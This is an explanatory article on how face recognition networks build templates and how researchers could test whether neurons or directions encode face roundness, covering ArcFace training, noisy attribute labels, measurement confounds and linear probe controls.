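# Which neurons encode face roundness? Locating a learned feature in a face recognition network

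## How does a network learn to recognise faces, and what would it mean for neurons to encode roundness?

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, border posts to check travellers, and police to search collections of photographs. Since the 2010s the leading systems have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples. On a US government test of matching travellers to visa photographs, the best systems missed the right person in only 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025).

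It is much harder to say what such a network has learned. A person might describe a face as round. Nobody programs a recognition network to measure roundness, but something like roundness may well be among the many thousands of numbers it computes to reach its answer. To find out whether it is, and where, we first need to understand how the network computes those numbers.

### From photograph to template

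One frame from a surveillance camera contains about 2 million pixel values. A detector locates the face and marks five points on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then moves the image until those points lie close to fixed target positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026), a critique of the technology, traces the reduction from 2 million values to 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

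The alignment step preserves roundness. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) specifies that the usual transformation consists of rotation, shifting and uniform scaling, with no shear, so a face whose width is 0.8 of its height keeps that ratio in the crop. Stretching every face to a standard width and height would have erased the difference between a round face and a long one before the image reached the network. Tight cropping is a smaller worry, but it can trim the outline of the cheeks and jaw, and Kim and colleagues show that crops have become tighter over the years.

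The crop enters the network as 37,632 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Most recognisers process it with convolutional layers. A neuron in the first of these layers multiplies the values in one small patch of the crop by learned weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear step. The output is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Other neurons apply the same weights to other patches, and together they form a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) labels a neuron by its layer, position and channel number, while a channel covers every position. A layer with 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid therefore has 200,704 neurons but only 64 learned patterns. The distinction matters for roundness because a single neuron might respond to a curved edge where the left cheek normally lies, while the rest of its channel responds to the same curve at the forehead, the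 chin or the collar.

Each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, so its neurons can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Some newer recognisers are transformers, which cut the crop into patches and combine information from all of them at once. Transformers have neurons but no convolutional channels. Both types take a face crop as input and output a list of numbers. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) studied four recognisers, including both types, and all four turn a 112 by 112 crop into 512 numbers.

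Those 512 numbers are the template. Each is the activation of one neuron in the final layer, and together they locate the face as a point in a space with 512 axes. The activations of any earlier layer define a space in the same way, with one axis per neuron. A direction in such a space is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, adding 0.6 times one activation to 0.8 times another gives a new number for every face. A single neuron is the direction that puts all the weight on one axis, so checking only single neurons for roundness covers a tiny fraction of the possible directions.

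### Comparing two templates

To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system measures the angle between their templates. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when two templates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

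Suppose three photographs have the templates (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, −2, 1), each of length 3. The similarity between the first two is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89, and between the first and third it is (2 − 4 + 2) / 9 = 0. Real templates show a similar pattern. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) measured the distances a common recogniser produces on a standard set of photographs of public figures. Those distances correspond to an average similarity of about 0.71 between photographs of the same person and about 0.00 between photographs of different people.

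A pair of faces counts as a match if its score exceeds a threshold, which operators choose to suit their purpose. The surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) declares a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses 0.72, which its developers picked on a validation set of only 200 pairs. Both systems use the same family of network, but a pair that scores 0.5 would match in the first and not in the second. Whether a facial feature "changes the decision" therefore depends partly on the threshold, which is not part of the network.

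### Training on identities

During training, the network learns to pick the right person from a fixed list, a task it will not perform in use. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained networks on several collections, one of them with 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, using only the identity of the person in each photograph as a label. For training, an extra layer on top of the template holds 512 weights for each person on the list. These weights act as that person's centre, a point towards which the person's templates should gather. The smaller the angle between a template and a centre, the higher the score for that person. A loss function converts the scores into probabilities and gives a large penalty when the right person's probability is low. Training repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce this penalty.

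ArcFace's contribution was to make the task artificially harder. For one photograph the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle between the template and the right person's centre, the θⱼ are its angles to everybody else's centres, s is a scaling factor of 64, and m is the margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. The margin applies only to the right person. It makes each template count as 29 degrees further from its own centre than it really is.

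Suppose a template lies 30 degrees from the right centre and 60 degrees from one rival. Without the margin, the scores are 64 × 0.87 = 55.4 and 64 × 0.5 = 32. The right person's probability is then practically 1 and the loss is practically zero, so training changes almost nothing. With the margin, the right person's score falls to 33.3, barely above the rival's 32. The probability drops to about 0.79, and the loss is no longer negligible. Training therefore continues to pull photographs of one person together well past the point where ordinary classification would have stopped.

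Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect on people who were not in the training set. The average angle between a photograph and the centre of that person's photographs fell from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees with the margin. The average angle between one person's centre and the nearest other person's rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees. So on new faces, the margin mostly tightened each person's cluster and did little to push the clusters apart. Kim and colleagues report that losses of this kind still dominate, now with public training sets of up to 42 million images of 2 million people.

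After training, the engineers discard the classifying layer because it can only identify people in the training set. For 85,000 people, this layer contains about 43.5 million weights, roughly as many as an entire 50-layer recogniser. The rest of the network produces templates, and it can do so as readily for a stranger's face as for a familiar one.

### Why roundness might appear anyway

No step in this process explicitly involves roundness. None of the five landmarks lies on the outline of the face, the labels are identities, and the loss depends only on angles. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) illustrates the general point with cats, which computers now recognise easily even though no programmer ever worked out how to isolate "catness".

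The loss can still reward roundness indirectly. Suppose two people on the training list have similar eyes, noses and mouths, but one has a round face and the other a long one. The penalty on both people's photographs stays high while their templates point in nearly the same direction. Changing the weights so that the template depends on the width of the cheeks would lower the penalty, and training finds changes of this kind. But the feature has to be reasonably stable across photographs of one person, or it will spread that person's templates apart.

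Leroy and colleagues found this pattern for facial attributes in general. They ran photographs of 1,965 celebrities, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling, through five recognition networks. For a large majority of the attributes, the distance between two people's templates depended on whether they shared the attribute, even though the networks were trained only on identity labels. Attributes that stay constant across one person's photographs tended to influence the distance more. The rank correlation between an attribute's variability and its influence was between −0.57 and −0.66 in all five networks.

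Roundness should do fairly well by this standard, though probably less well than sex, because weight, age, expression and camera angle all alter how round a face looks. But this doesn't guarantee that a network will learn roundness, because the loss rewards telling people apart whether or not the features used match a human word. A network could respond to jaw width, cheek fullness and chin length separately without combining them into anything a person would call roundness.

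Developers can also train a network on named attributes, but this improves accuracy only a little. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained one network on identities alone and others on identities plus groups of attributes. Adding attributes raised average accuracy from 84.13% to 84.74% at best. None of the 19 attributes describes the outline of the face.

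### Three things "encodes" can mean

The claim that a network encodes roundness can mean that roundness is readable, so that somebody with access to the activations could work out how round a face is. It can mean that particular neurons are selective, so that they activate differently for round faces and long ones. Or it can mean that the network uses roundness information, so that changing that information would change its decisions about who is who. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

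A toy network with two neurons shows how roundness can be readable without any neuron worth calling a roundness neuron.

| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round face, dim light | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Long face, dim light | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| Round face, bright light | 51 | 49 | +2 |
| Long face, bright light | 49 | 51 | −2 |

Subtracting B from A reveals the shape of the face every time. Yet neuron A looks like a brightness detector. Lighting moves it by 40 and roundness by 2, and its correlation with roundness is only 0.05. Anyone who went through the neurons one at a time would pass over both. The information lies along a direction that runs between the two axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the same geometry: turning two features by 45 degrees relative to the neurons makes every neuron respond to both, and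 no information is lost. (Neurons with several meanings are common in real networks, and not only for this reason.)

Suppose the network also has a neuron C, whose activation is 1 for every round face and 0 for every long one. C is perfectly selective, but if the next layer multiplies its activation by zero, the network computes roundness without using it, and switching C off changes no template or decision.

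In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read out the details of a task after excluding every individually selective neuron. They also note that in artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task. But they cite other experiments in which changing an interpretable neuron did alter a network's behaviour. They conclude that a single neuron should be treated as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies, and tested.

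The network's use of a feature is also a matter of degree, especially in the template, where all 512 numbers enter the cosine. Todorov and colleagues shifted templates along each of 8,192 directions, many of which matched describable features such as baldness, and checked whether photographs of the same person still matched. The most disruptive direction raised the rate of missed matches by only half a percentage point, from 0.23% to 0.73%. The effect may have been small because the matching threshold was lenient, rather than because no single feature matters much to recognition. Each shift was as long as the template itself. A shift of that length at right angles to the template turns it by 45 degrees, which would cut a typical same-person similarity from 0.71 to roughly 0.50. The threshold was low enough to accept 1% of pairs of different people, so most same-person pairs would probably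 still have matched after such a drop. The test also counted only missed matches, so it could have overlooked a feature that matters mainly for telling different people apart.

Each meaning therefore needs its own experiment. Testing readability requires a model that predicts roundness from activations, testing selectivity requires comparing neurons across many faces, and testing use requires changing the network's internals and seeing how the scores change. All three experiments need a number for how round each face is, and there is no agreed way to assign one.

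## How can the roundness of a face be measured?

People can rate a face's roundness by eye, software can calculate it from the face's outline, or a 3D face model can generate faces with shapes the experimenter chooses. The choice matters because a neuron that tracks jaw width could appear to encode roundness under one measure but not under another.

### Labels from people

Much of the research on facial attributes uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, but none is for roundness. The closest are Oval Face and Chubby, which apply to 28.3% and 5.8% of the training photographs, according to *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020). Chubby is a poor substitute for roundness because it describes fat as much as outline. Oval Face is also a poor substitute, because an oval face is between round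 and long, so a face without the label could be round, long or square.

It is also unclear how the labels were made. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that CelebA's creators credit a professional labelling company but give no further details. To see how well people can agree on such labels, Wu and colleagues had two annotators label 1,000 CelebA images independently. The two disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about Oval Face on 466, when coin tosses would have produced about 500 disagreements.

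Chubby had far fewer disagreements, 110, but a rare label produces few disagreements even when annotators assign it at random. If each annotator had called a random 5.8% of the faces chubby, they would have disagreed on about 109 images. They probably used the label more often than that, which would make 110 better than chance, but the number of disagreements alone isn't enough to confirm this.

Another test by Wu and colleagues does allow for rarity. They found 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs in CelebA and counted the pairs whose two copies had different labels. They then divided by the number that random labelling would produce:

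inconsistency = differing pairs / (2p(1 − p) × all pairs)

Here p is the share of photographs with the label. For Oval Face, random labelling would give about 1,845 differing pairs and the actual number was 535, so the inconsistency is 0.29. For Chubby, the numbers are 662 and 159, which gives 0.24, nearly as high as for Oval Face. The inconsistency for Eyeglasses is 0.02.

Labels this noisy limit what later experiments can find. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and attributes much of the trouble classifiers have with CelebA to poor labelling. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, report that even a network trained on the attributes reached only 73.7% accuracy on Oval Face, compared with 99.5% on eyeglasses. Answering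 "not oval" every time would score about 72% if the test photographs have the same share of oval faces as the training ones. Failing to find Oval Face in a recogniser's neurons would therefore be weak evidence that the recogniser does not use face shape.

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of about 13,200 photographs, has a Round Face label, but the label comes from a classifier rather than directly from people. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) paid online workers to mark example images, with three workers per image, and kept a label only when all three agreed. This rule removed most faces of middling roundness before training. Classifiers trained on the remaining examples were right about Round Face 74.3% of the time on held-out images, compared with 70.3% for Oval Face and 95.3% for Smiling.

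Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) extended such labels to 3.3 million photographs in *MAAD-Face*. They trained new classifiers on the CelebA and LFW labels, applied them to a larger collection, and kept only the confident predictions. Three evaluators then checked all three datasets, judging 50 photographs with each label and 50 without it. The counts below follow from the paper's reported accuracy and precision.

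| Label and dataset | Label "yes": evaluators agreed | Label "no": evaluators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Round Face, LFW | 36 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Round Face, MAAD-Face | 28 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Oval Face, CelebA | 46 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Chubby, CelebA | 33 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Chubby, LFW | 8 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Chubby, MAAD-Face | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The evaluators accepted nearly all of CelebA's "Oval Face" labels, but they also thought 34 of the 50 faces labelled as not oval were oval. They rejected nearly half of the "round" labels in MAAD-Face. Each photograph received about one judgement on average, so some of these errors may be the evaluators' own. Terhörst and colleagues advise treating the figures only as indicators.

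The classifiers that labelled MAAD-Face worked from templates produced by FaceNet, an older recogniser, rather than from the photographs. Its Round Face labels are therefore necessarily readable from at least one network's templates. A researcher who used them to look for roundness in another recogniser might only find whatever the labelling classifier had learned, which could include age or sex.

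### Measurements from the outline

Software can also locate landmarks on a face and calculate its proportions. *AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), a study of how similar two faces look to people, used this method to measure several graded properties, including the aspect ratio of the face (from short and wide to tall and narrow), the cheeks (sunken to puffy), the jaw (narrow to wide) and the chin (pointed to square). The everyday meaning of "round" depends on all four, but they don't always go together. For example, a short, wide face can have hollow cheeks.

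The simplest score is width divided by height. Another candidate is circularity, a standard measure of how close a shape is to a circle:

circularity = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle scores 1 and every other shape scores less, but real faces all get very similar scores. Treating the face as an ellipse gives the following values.

| Height relative to width | Width / height | Circularity |
|---|---|---|
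| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

From the shortest to the longest of these faces, the ratio falls by a quarter but circularity falls by only 7%. Circularity is also sensitive to errors in the outline, because it depends on the square of the perimeter. If stray hair or jittery landmarks make the measured outline of the middle face 3% longer, its circularity drops from 0.96 to 0.90, the value for a smooth ellipse 1.7 times as tall as it is wide.

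The ratio alone can't distinguish a square from a circle, since both score 1, but jaw curvature can help. The curvature of an outline at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Curvature stays fairly even along a round jaw. A square jaw has flat stretches with a sharp corner on each side, and a pointed jaw has a single peak in curvature at the chin. Multiplying curvature by face width removes the effect of image size. A reasonable geometric score would combine the ratio with a measure of how evenly the jaw curves, though geometry doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

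The height of a face is hard to measure because hair often hides the top of the forehead. For this reason, the widely used 68-point landmark scheme, which follows the jaw from ear to ear, has no points above the eyebrows. Measuring from brow to chin avoids this problem but leaves out the forehead, which also affects how round a face looks.

### Faces built to order

With a 3D face model, the experimenter can set the shape instead of measuring it. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, used a model built from scans of 872 real faces. In outline, it works like this:

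shape = average for the chosen age, sex and ethnicity + c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

Each p is a pattern of movements of points on the face's surface, and each coefficient c sets how strongly that pattern applies. The model calculates surface colour separately. Xu and colleagues also varied expression, head pose and lighting, and rendered 26 million images of 2,000 invented people. They used these images to test whether a network relied more on shape or on surface colour.

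A combination of coefficients can represent roundness, though no single coefficient does. Suppose the average face is 140 mm wide and 190 mm tall. One unit of the first pattern adds 4 mm to the width and 3 mm to the height, and one unit of the second adds 1 mm and 6 mm. Setting c₁ to 2 and c₂ to −1 then adds 7 mm to the width and leaves the height unchanged, which raises the ratio of width to height from 0.74 to 0.77. The new face differs from the old one only in shape, but the same two patterns probably move the nose and eyes as well. Using more patterns would let the experimenter change the roundness while keeping the nose and eyes in place.

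### What can pass for roundness

A confound is a property that varies with roundness and can be mistaken for it. The CelebA labels have many confounds. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* reports that 88% of the faces labelled Chubby are also labelled male, while 68% of those labelled Oval Face are not. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) grouped the labels by how often they occur together. Oval Face was in the same group as Young, Smiling, Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick. Chubby was grouped with Male, Gray Hair, Goatee and Wearing Necktie, and its correlation with Double Chin was 0.53. A neuron that responds to lipstick could easily be mistaken for an oval-face neuron, and one that responds to beards for a chubby-face neuron.

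Body weight is the hardest confound to handle because fuller cheeks are part of what people mean by a round face, so controlling for weight may also remove most of the roundness. Ancestry is a confound when groups in the photographs differ in average face shape, because a neuron that responds to skin colour will then correlate with the width-to-height ratio. Smiling lifts and widens the cheeks, while opening the mouth lengthens the face. Hair can hide the outline of the face, and a beard can change its apparent shape.

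Head tilt and camera distance also distort the measurement. If the face were flat, tipping the head 20 degrees forward or back would shorten its image by 6% and raise a width-to-height ratio of 0.71 to 0.76. Camera distance can have a larger effect. Suppose the widest points of the cheeks lie 6 cm further from the camera than the chin and forehead. At 1.5 metres, the cheeks then appear at 96% of their true relative width, and at 30 cm, the distance of a close selfie, at 83%. The same face looks about 13% narrower in the selfie, a bigger difference than that between many pairs of people, and alignment does not correct this.

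Alignment fixes the positions of the eyes and mouth in the cropped image, so the chin of a long face lies lower and may be cut off, while the image of a short face may include some neck or collar. A neuron that responds to collars could therefore correlate with roundness without responding to the face at all.

### Changing the shape and nothing else

Statistical adjustment can remove some of these effects from ordinary photographs, but only for measured confounds. With rendered faces, a face model can vary shape while holding age, sex, ethnicity, expression, pose, lighting and camera constant, though a wider cheek will still catch the light differently. Recognisers trained on photographs may also respond oddly to rendered faces, so results on rendered faces need checking on real ones.

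Editing photographs keeps the faces realistic but gives up some control. Huang and colleagues changed properties such as jaw width by warping, moving the landmarks and stretching the image to match. This leaves the person's expression and the lighting largely unchanged, but widening the cheeks also stretches the skin and distorts the surrounding hair and background. Huang and colleagues masked the background and excluded faces with glasses or heavy facial hair. They changed between 3 and 15 properties in each edit, which suited a study of overall similarity, but a test of roundness would have to change only one.

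Generative networks offer another way to edit. They turn a list of numbers into a realistic face, and moving the list along a suitable direction makes the face look older, say, or chubbier. But a direction learned from CelebA's labels would carry the confounds in those labels, so a chubbier face would probably also come out more masculine. If r is the direction for roundness and s the direction for sex, both of length 1, the experimenter can subtract the overlap and move along

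r − (r · s)s

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and s = (1, 0), the overlap r · s is 0.6 and the corrected direction is (0, 0.8). Moving along it raises the roundness score and does not change the sex score.

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* used this correction the other way round, to change a face's apparent sex while preserving one chosen attribute. Other attributes still drifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's score moved by an average of 0.27 for Young, 0.23 for High Cheekbones and 0.18 for Smiling. Some of that drift was inevitable in an edit that changes sex, but a roundness edit would have its own side effects, and correcting for sex would not remove the others. The drift was worse when the edit aimed at a rare combination of attributes, which is a concern for roundness because women labelled Chubby make up only about 0.7% of CelebA's training photographs.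 A sensible precaution is to measure every face again after editing and discard the pairs in which age, sex or expression has shifted.

### A matter of degree

Most faces are neither clearly round nor clearly long. CelebA's Big Nose label has a similar problem, because most photographs fall between the extremes and different annotators probably marked them differently. Yet many tools for finding features in networks are designed for features that are either present or absent. Measuring selectivity, for example, usually involves splitting the faces into a round group and a long one. If the split were at a width-to-height ratio of 0.75, faces at 0.74 and 0.76 would be in opposite groups, while faces at 0.76 and 0.90 would be in the same one.

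Keeping only the roundest and longest faces makes the groups more distinct but inflates the result. Suppose a neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.3 with roundness, and both follow a bell curve. Its average activation differs by 0.48 standard deviations between the rounder and longer halves of all the faces, but by 0.84 between the roundest and longest fifths. The same neuron therefore looks nearly twice as selective. Correlating activations with a graded roundness score over all the faces avoids this inflation.

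People can supply a graded score too, if they compare faces instead of labelling them one at a time. Parikh and Grauman (2011) reported clear advantages for relative attributes of this kind over yes-or-no prediction, on images of faces and natural scenes. To score roundness, an experimenter would show people two faces, ask which is rounder, and fit a score to each face so that

probability that A looks rounder than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

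If 73% of people pick face A as rounder than face B, A's score is about 1 point higher than B's. The nearest existing data come from Huang and colleagues, who collected 72,450 usable judgements about which of two edited faces was more like an original in one respect, such as aspect ratio or cheek shape. Those judgements are about similarity, so they would not give a roundness score directly.

Such a score could also depend on who the raters are. When Huang and colleagues asked White and Asian participants about the overall similarity of faces, both groups were more sensitive to aspect ratio in faces from their own group and to cheek shape in faces from the other group. If judgements of roundness follow the same pattern, panels from different groups could rank the same faces differently, and the search could find different neurons depending on whose scores it used.

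## Can face shape be read out of the network's activations?

Face shape can be partly read out of the network's activations. The usual method is to fit a formula that predicts a face's roundness score from the activations, then test it on new people. Templates predict chubbiness well and oval faces poorly. There are two published results for round faces, but one depends on three test photographs and the other on labels made by software.

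### Fitting a probe

A linear probe predicts the score as a weighted sum of activations:

predicted roundness = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the activations of n neurons for one photograph, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The experimenter runs a few thousand photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. A standard calculation then finds the weights that minimise

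Σ (roundness score − predicted roundness)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The sum over the photographs penalises errors. The term with λ penalises large weights, which could otherwise let the probe fit chance patterns in the sample. If the photographs have only yes-or-no labels, the experimenter fits a probability instead of a score, but the probe still uses a single weighted sum of the activations.

The probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum of the activations, because a large enough network could calculate roundness even from raw pixels, which don't encode it in any interesting sense. A weighted sum can recover roundness only if earlier layers have already done most of the computation. The next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the same activations, so it could extract anything that a linear probe can.

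The template is the easiest place to start because it has only 512 numbers, but it may not be the best. *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild* (2016) reported that middle layers predicted facial attributes more accurately than the final ones. This is plausible because training pushes the network to discard whatever varies between photographs of one person. But earlier layers are larger, and the 64-channel layer in the earlier example would need 200,704 weights. Averaging each channel over the whole image cuts this to 64, but then a curved edge at the cheek counts the same as one at the collar. Averaging within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid gives 1,024 numbers and preserves approximate position.

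### Ruling out a false success

A probe with many weights can look successful by luck. Suppose the experimenter has 1,000 photographs and 512 neurons, sets λ to zero, and replaces the roundness scores with random numbers. On average, the probe will still explain 512/999, or about 51%, of the variance in the scores used to fit it. This is a correlation of roughly 0.72 between the probe's predictions and the random scores. On new photographs the correlation would be about zero, so a probe should be judged only on photographs that weren't used to fit it.

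The test photographs should also show people who are not in the fitting set. A recogniser gives similar templates to all photographs of one person. If ten photographs of a round-faced man go into the fitting set and an eleventh into the test set, the probe can classify the eleventh correctly because its template is similar to the other ten, without using any information about face shape.

Shuffling the labels can expose this kind of leak. The experimenter reassigns the roundness scores at random and repeats the whole procedure, and the probe should now fail. It is better to shuffle scores between people than between photographs, so that all photographs of a person share the same wrong score. A probe that recognizes individuals will still predict those scores well if the same people appear in both the training and test sets. Shuffling between photographs would make that probe fail too, so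 the test would miss the leak.

Another comparison uses an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about the image, and because alignment puts the eyes and mouth in fixed positions, the edges of a wide face fall on fairly predictable pixels. If a probe reached a correlation of 0.70 with roundness in the trained network and 0.60 in the untrained one, training would account for only a small part of the result.

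Neither check rules out confounds. To test for them, the experimenter can first predict roundness from age, sex, body weight and head pose alone, and then measure how much adding the activations improves the prediction. If there is no improvement, the probe may have been predicting roundness from information about sex or weight in the activations.

In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) give a good example of controls, though for a slightly different task. They fitted a linear map from face templates to the internal representation of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. This amounts to fitting hundreds of linear probes at once, with CLIP's numbers as the targets instead of human labels. A user could then search a collection of templates with a phrase such as "a person wearing eyeglasses".

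On CelebA, with different people in the fitting and test sets, the mapped templates had a mean average precision between 0.46 and 0.54, depending on the recogniser. (A score of 1 means that every matching face ranks above every other face.) CLIP's own representation of the photographs scored 0.56. Templates scored 0.20 with either a random map or no map, so the fitted weights must account for the difference. A second collection had no identity labels, so the same person could appear in both sets. Rubab and colleagues grouped similar-looking templates and kept each group on one side of the split, which changed the scores by at most 0.03. However, their CelebA score is an average over 22 descriptions, so it does not show how well face shape in particular can be read from the templates.

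### What probes have found in templates

The broadest survey is *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), from the group that made the MAAD-Face labels. They tried to predict 113 attributes from the templates of two recognisers, FaceNet (128 numbers) and ArcFace (512 numbers). They fitted their probe on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%. The probe was a small nonlinear neural network with hidden layers, so a success shows only that the templates contain the information in some form. Across the many probe sizes they tried, the accuracy for an attribute usually varied by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

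The table gives their results for face shape, with sex and eyeglasses for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on faces with the label and its accuracy on faces without it. Guessing scores 50%.

| Attribute and dataset | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male, CelebA | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses, CelebA | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Double Chin, CelebA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Chubby, CelebA | 86.5% | 83.1% |
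| High Cheekbones, CelebA | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Oval Face, CelebA | 63.4% | 61.9% |
| Oval Face, LFW | 82.7% | 71.6% |
| Square Face, LFW | 99.1% | 89.1% |
| Round Jaw, LFW | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| Round Face, LFW | 84.2% | 49.6% |

The Round Face row is almost worthless as evidence because it rests on so few round faces. LFW's labels are graded scores from a classifier, and Terhörst and colleagues kept only the faces with scores far enough from zero to look reliable. That left 9 round faces for fitting and 3 for testing, against 588 and 250 faces labelled as not round. The percentages imply that the FaceNet probe found all 3 round test faces but also called 79 of the 250 others round, while the ArcFace probe missed all 3 and called 2 of the others round. Getting one round face right or wrong changes the score by 17 points. Terhörst and colleagues list the attribute among those with too few examples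 to analyse.

The 99.1% for Square Face is also less impressive than it looks, because removing the doubtful cases leaves mostly clear ones, which are easier to tell apart. If most of the faces labelled square belong to men, the probe could also score well by detecting sex instead of face shape, since sex can be predicted from templates almost perfectly.

The CelebA results for Chubby and Oval Face are more informative, because the duplicate photographs that Wu and colleagues found provide a yardstick. If inconsistency is the measure defined earlier, the label on one copy of a photograph predicts the label on the other with a balanced accuracy of

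1 − inconsistency / 2

This comes to 88% for Chubby and about 86% for Oval Face. The FaceNet probe reached 86.5% on Chubby, nearly as good as looking up the label on an identical photograph. It reached only 63.4% on Oval Face, so inconsistent labels can't fully explain its errors there.

One possible reason is that oval faces are in the middle of the scale from round to long, and a weighted sum that rises steadily along the scale cannot single out the middle. A probe with hidden layers can in principle, but a graded roundness score would be easier to predict. Poor results on Oval Face therefore don't rule out good results on roundness. Terhörst and colleagues similarly note that any of their probes' failures could mean that the information is missing, that its pattern is too complicated, or that there are too few suitable examples.

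They did not report a comparison with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 86.5% for Chubby is due to the network's training. Keeping the people separate and using balanced accuracy does remove many ways to get a high score by accident.

The other published result for round faces does use a linear probe. In *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues fitted weighted sums to the templates of two networks, AdaFace and SwinFace, and tested them on a separate set of photographs of 500 people. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen face with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen face without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For Round Face, AdaFace's AUC was 0.87 with a separate probe for each attribute and 0.91 when they fitted 47 attributes together. SwinFace's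 was between 0.99 and 1.00.

These scores are high but hard to interpret. Classifiers produced the doubtful MAAD-Face labels from FaceNet templates, so a good score may mean only that AdaFace templates contain the same information. SwinFace was also trained on attribute recognition as well as face recognition, so its near-perfect score is weak evidence of what a network learns from identities alone.

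The AdaFace probes predicted sex with an AUC of only about 0.75, much worse than they predicted roundness. Manojlovska and colleagues infer that AdaFace removes attribute information during training, but the low score is more likely due to how the images were prepared or the probes were fitted. Terhörst and colleagues predicted sex from CelebA templates with over 98% accuracy in both of their networks, and when Rubab and colleagues searched AdaFace templates for descriptions of age, sex and ethnicity, they scored 0.72, close to CLIP's own 0.77. If so, the figure for roundness may also be too low, apart from any error caused by the doubtful labels.

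Manojlovska and colleagues also tried to describe templates in words. They adjusted CLIP's text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of numbers, to make each caption's numbers point in the same direction as the template of the face it described. They then scored new faces for each attribute by the cosine similarity between the face's template and a caption. For Round Face, this gave an AUC of 0.88 for SwinFace but only 0.59 for AdaFace, which is barely better than guessing. A weighted sum of the same 512 AdaFace numbers had reached 0.87, so the low caption score doesn't mean that AdaFace templates contain almost nothing about roundness.

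### From a probe to a direction

The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of activations. *Latent Feature Alignment* (2025) credits Kim and colleagues (2018) with the best-known version, the concept activation vector. To find one, the experimenter trains a linear classifier to separate activations for examples of a concept from activations for random images, and uses the classifier's weights as the concept's direction. For roundness, the random images should be faces too. With random images of anything at all, the direction would mostly separate faces from everything else. (Kim and colleagues also used these vectors to measure a concept's influence on a network's output, which is a separate test.)

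A simpler method needs no classifier. The experimenter averages the activations of the round faces, averages those of the long faces, and subtracts:

d = mean activations for round faces − mean activations for long faces

In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues tried both differences of means and regression weights on three recognisers. They moved a template along each direction and used a separate network, the Deep Face Decoder, to turn the result into an image. If a direction stands for head pose, the head in the decoded image should turn while the rest of the face stays the same.

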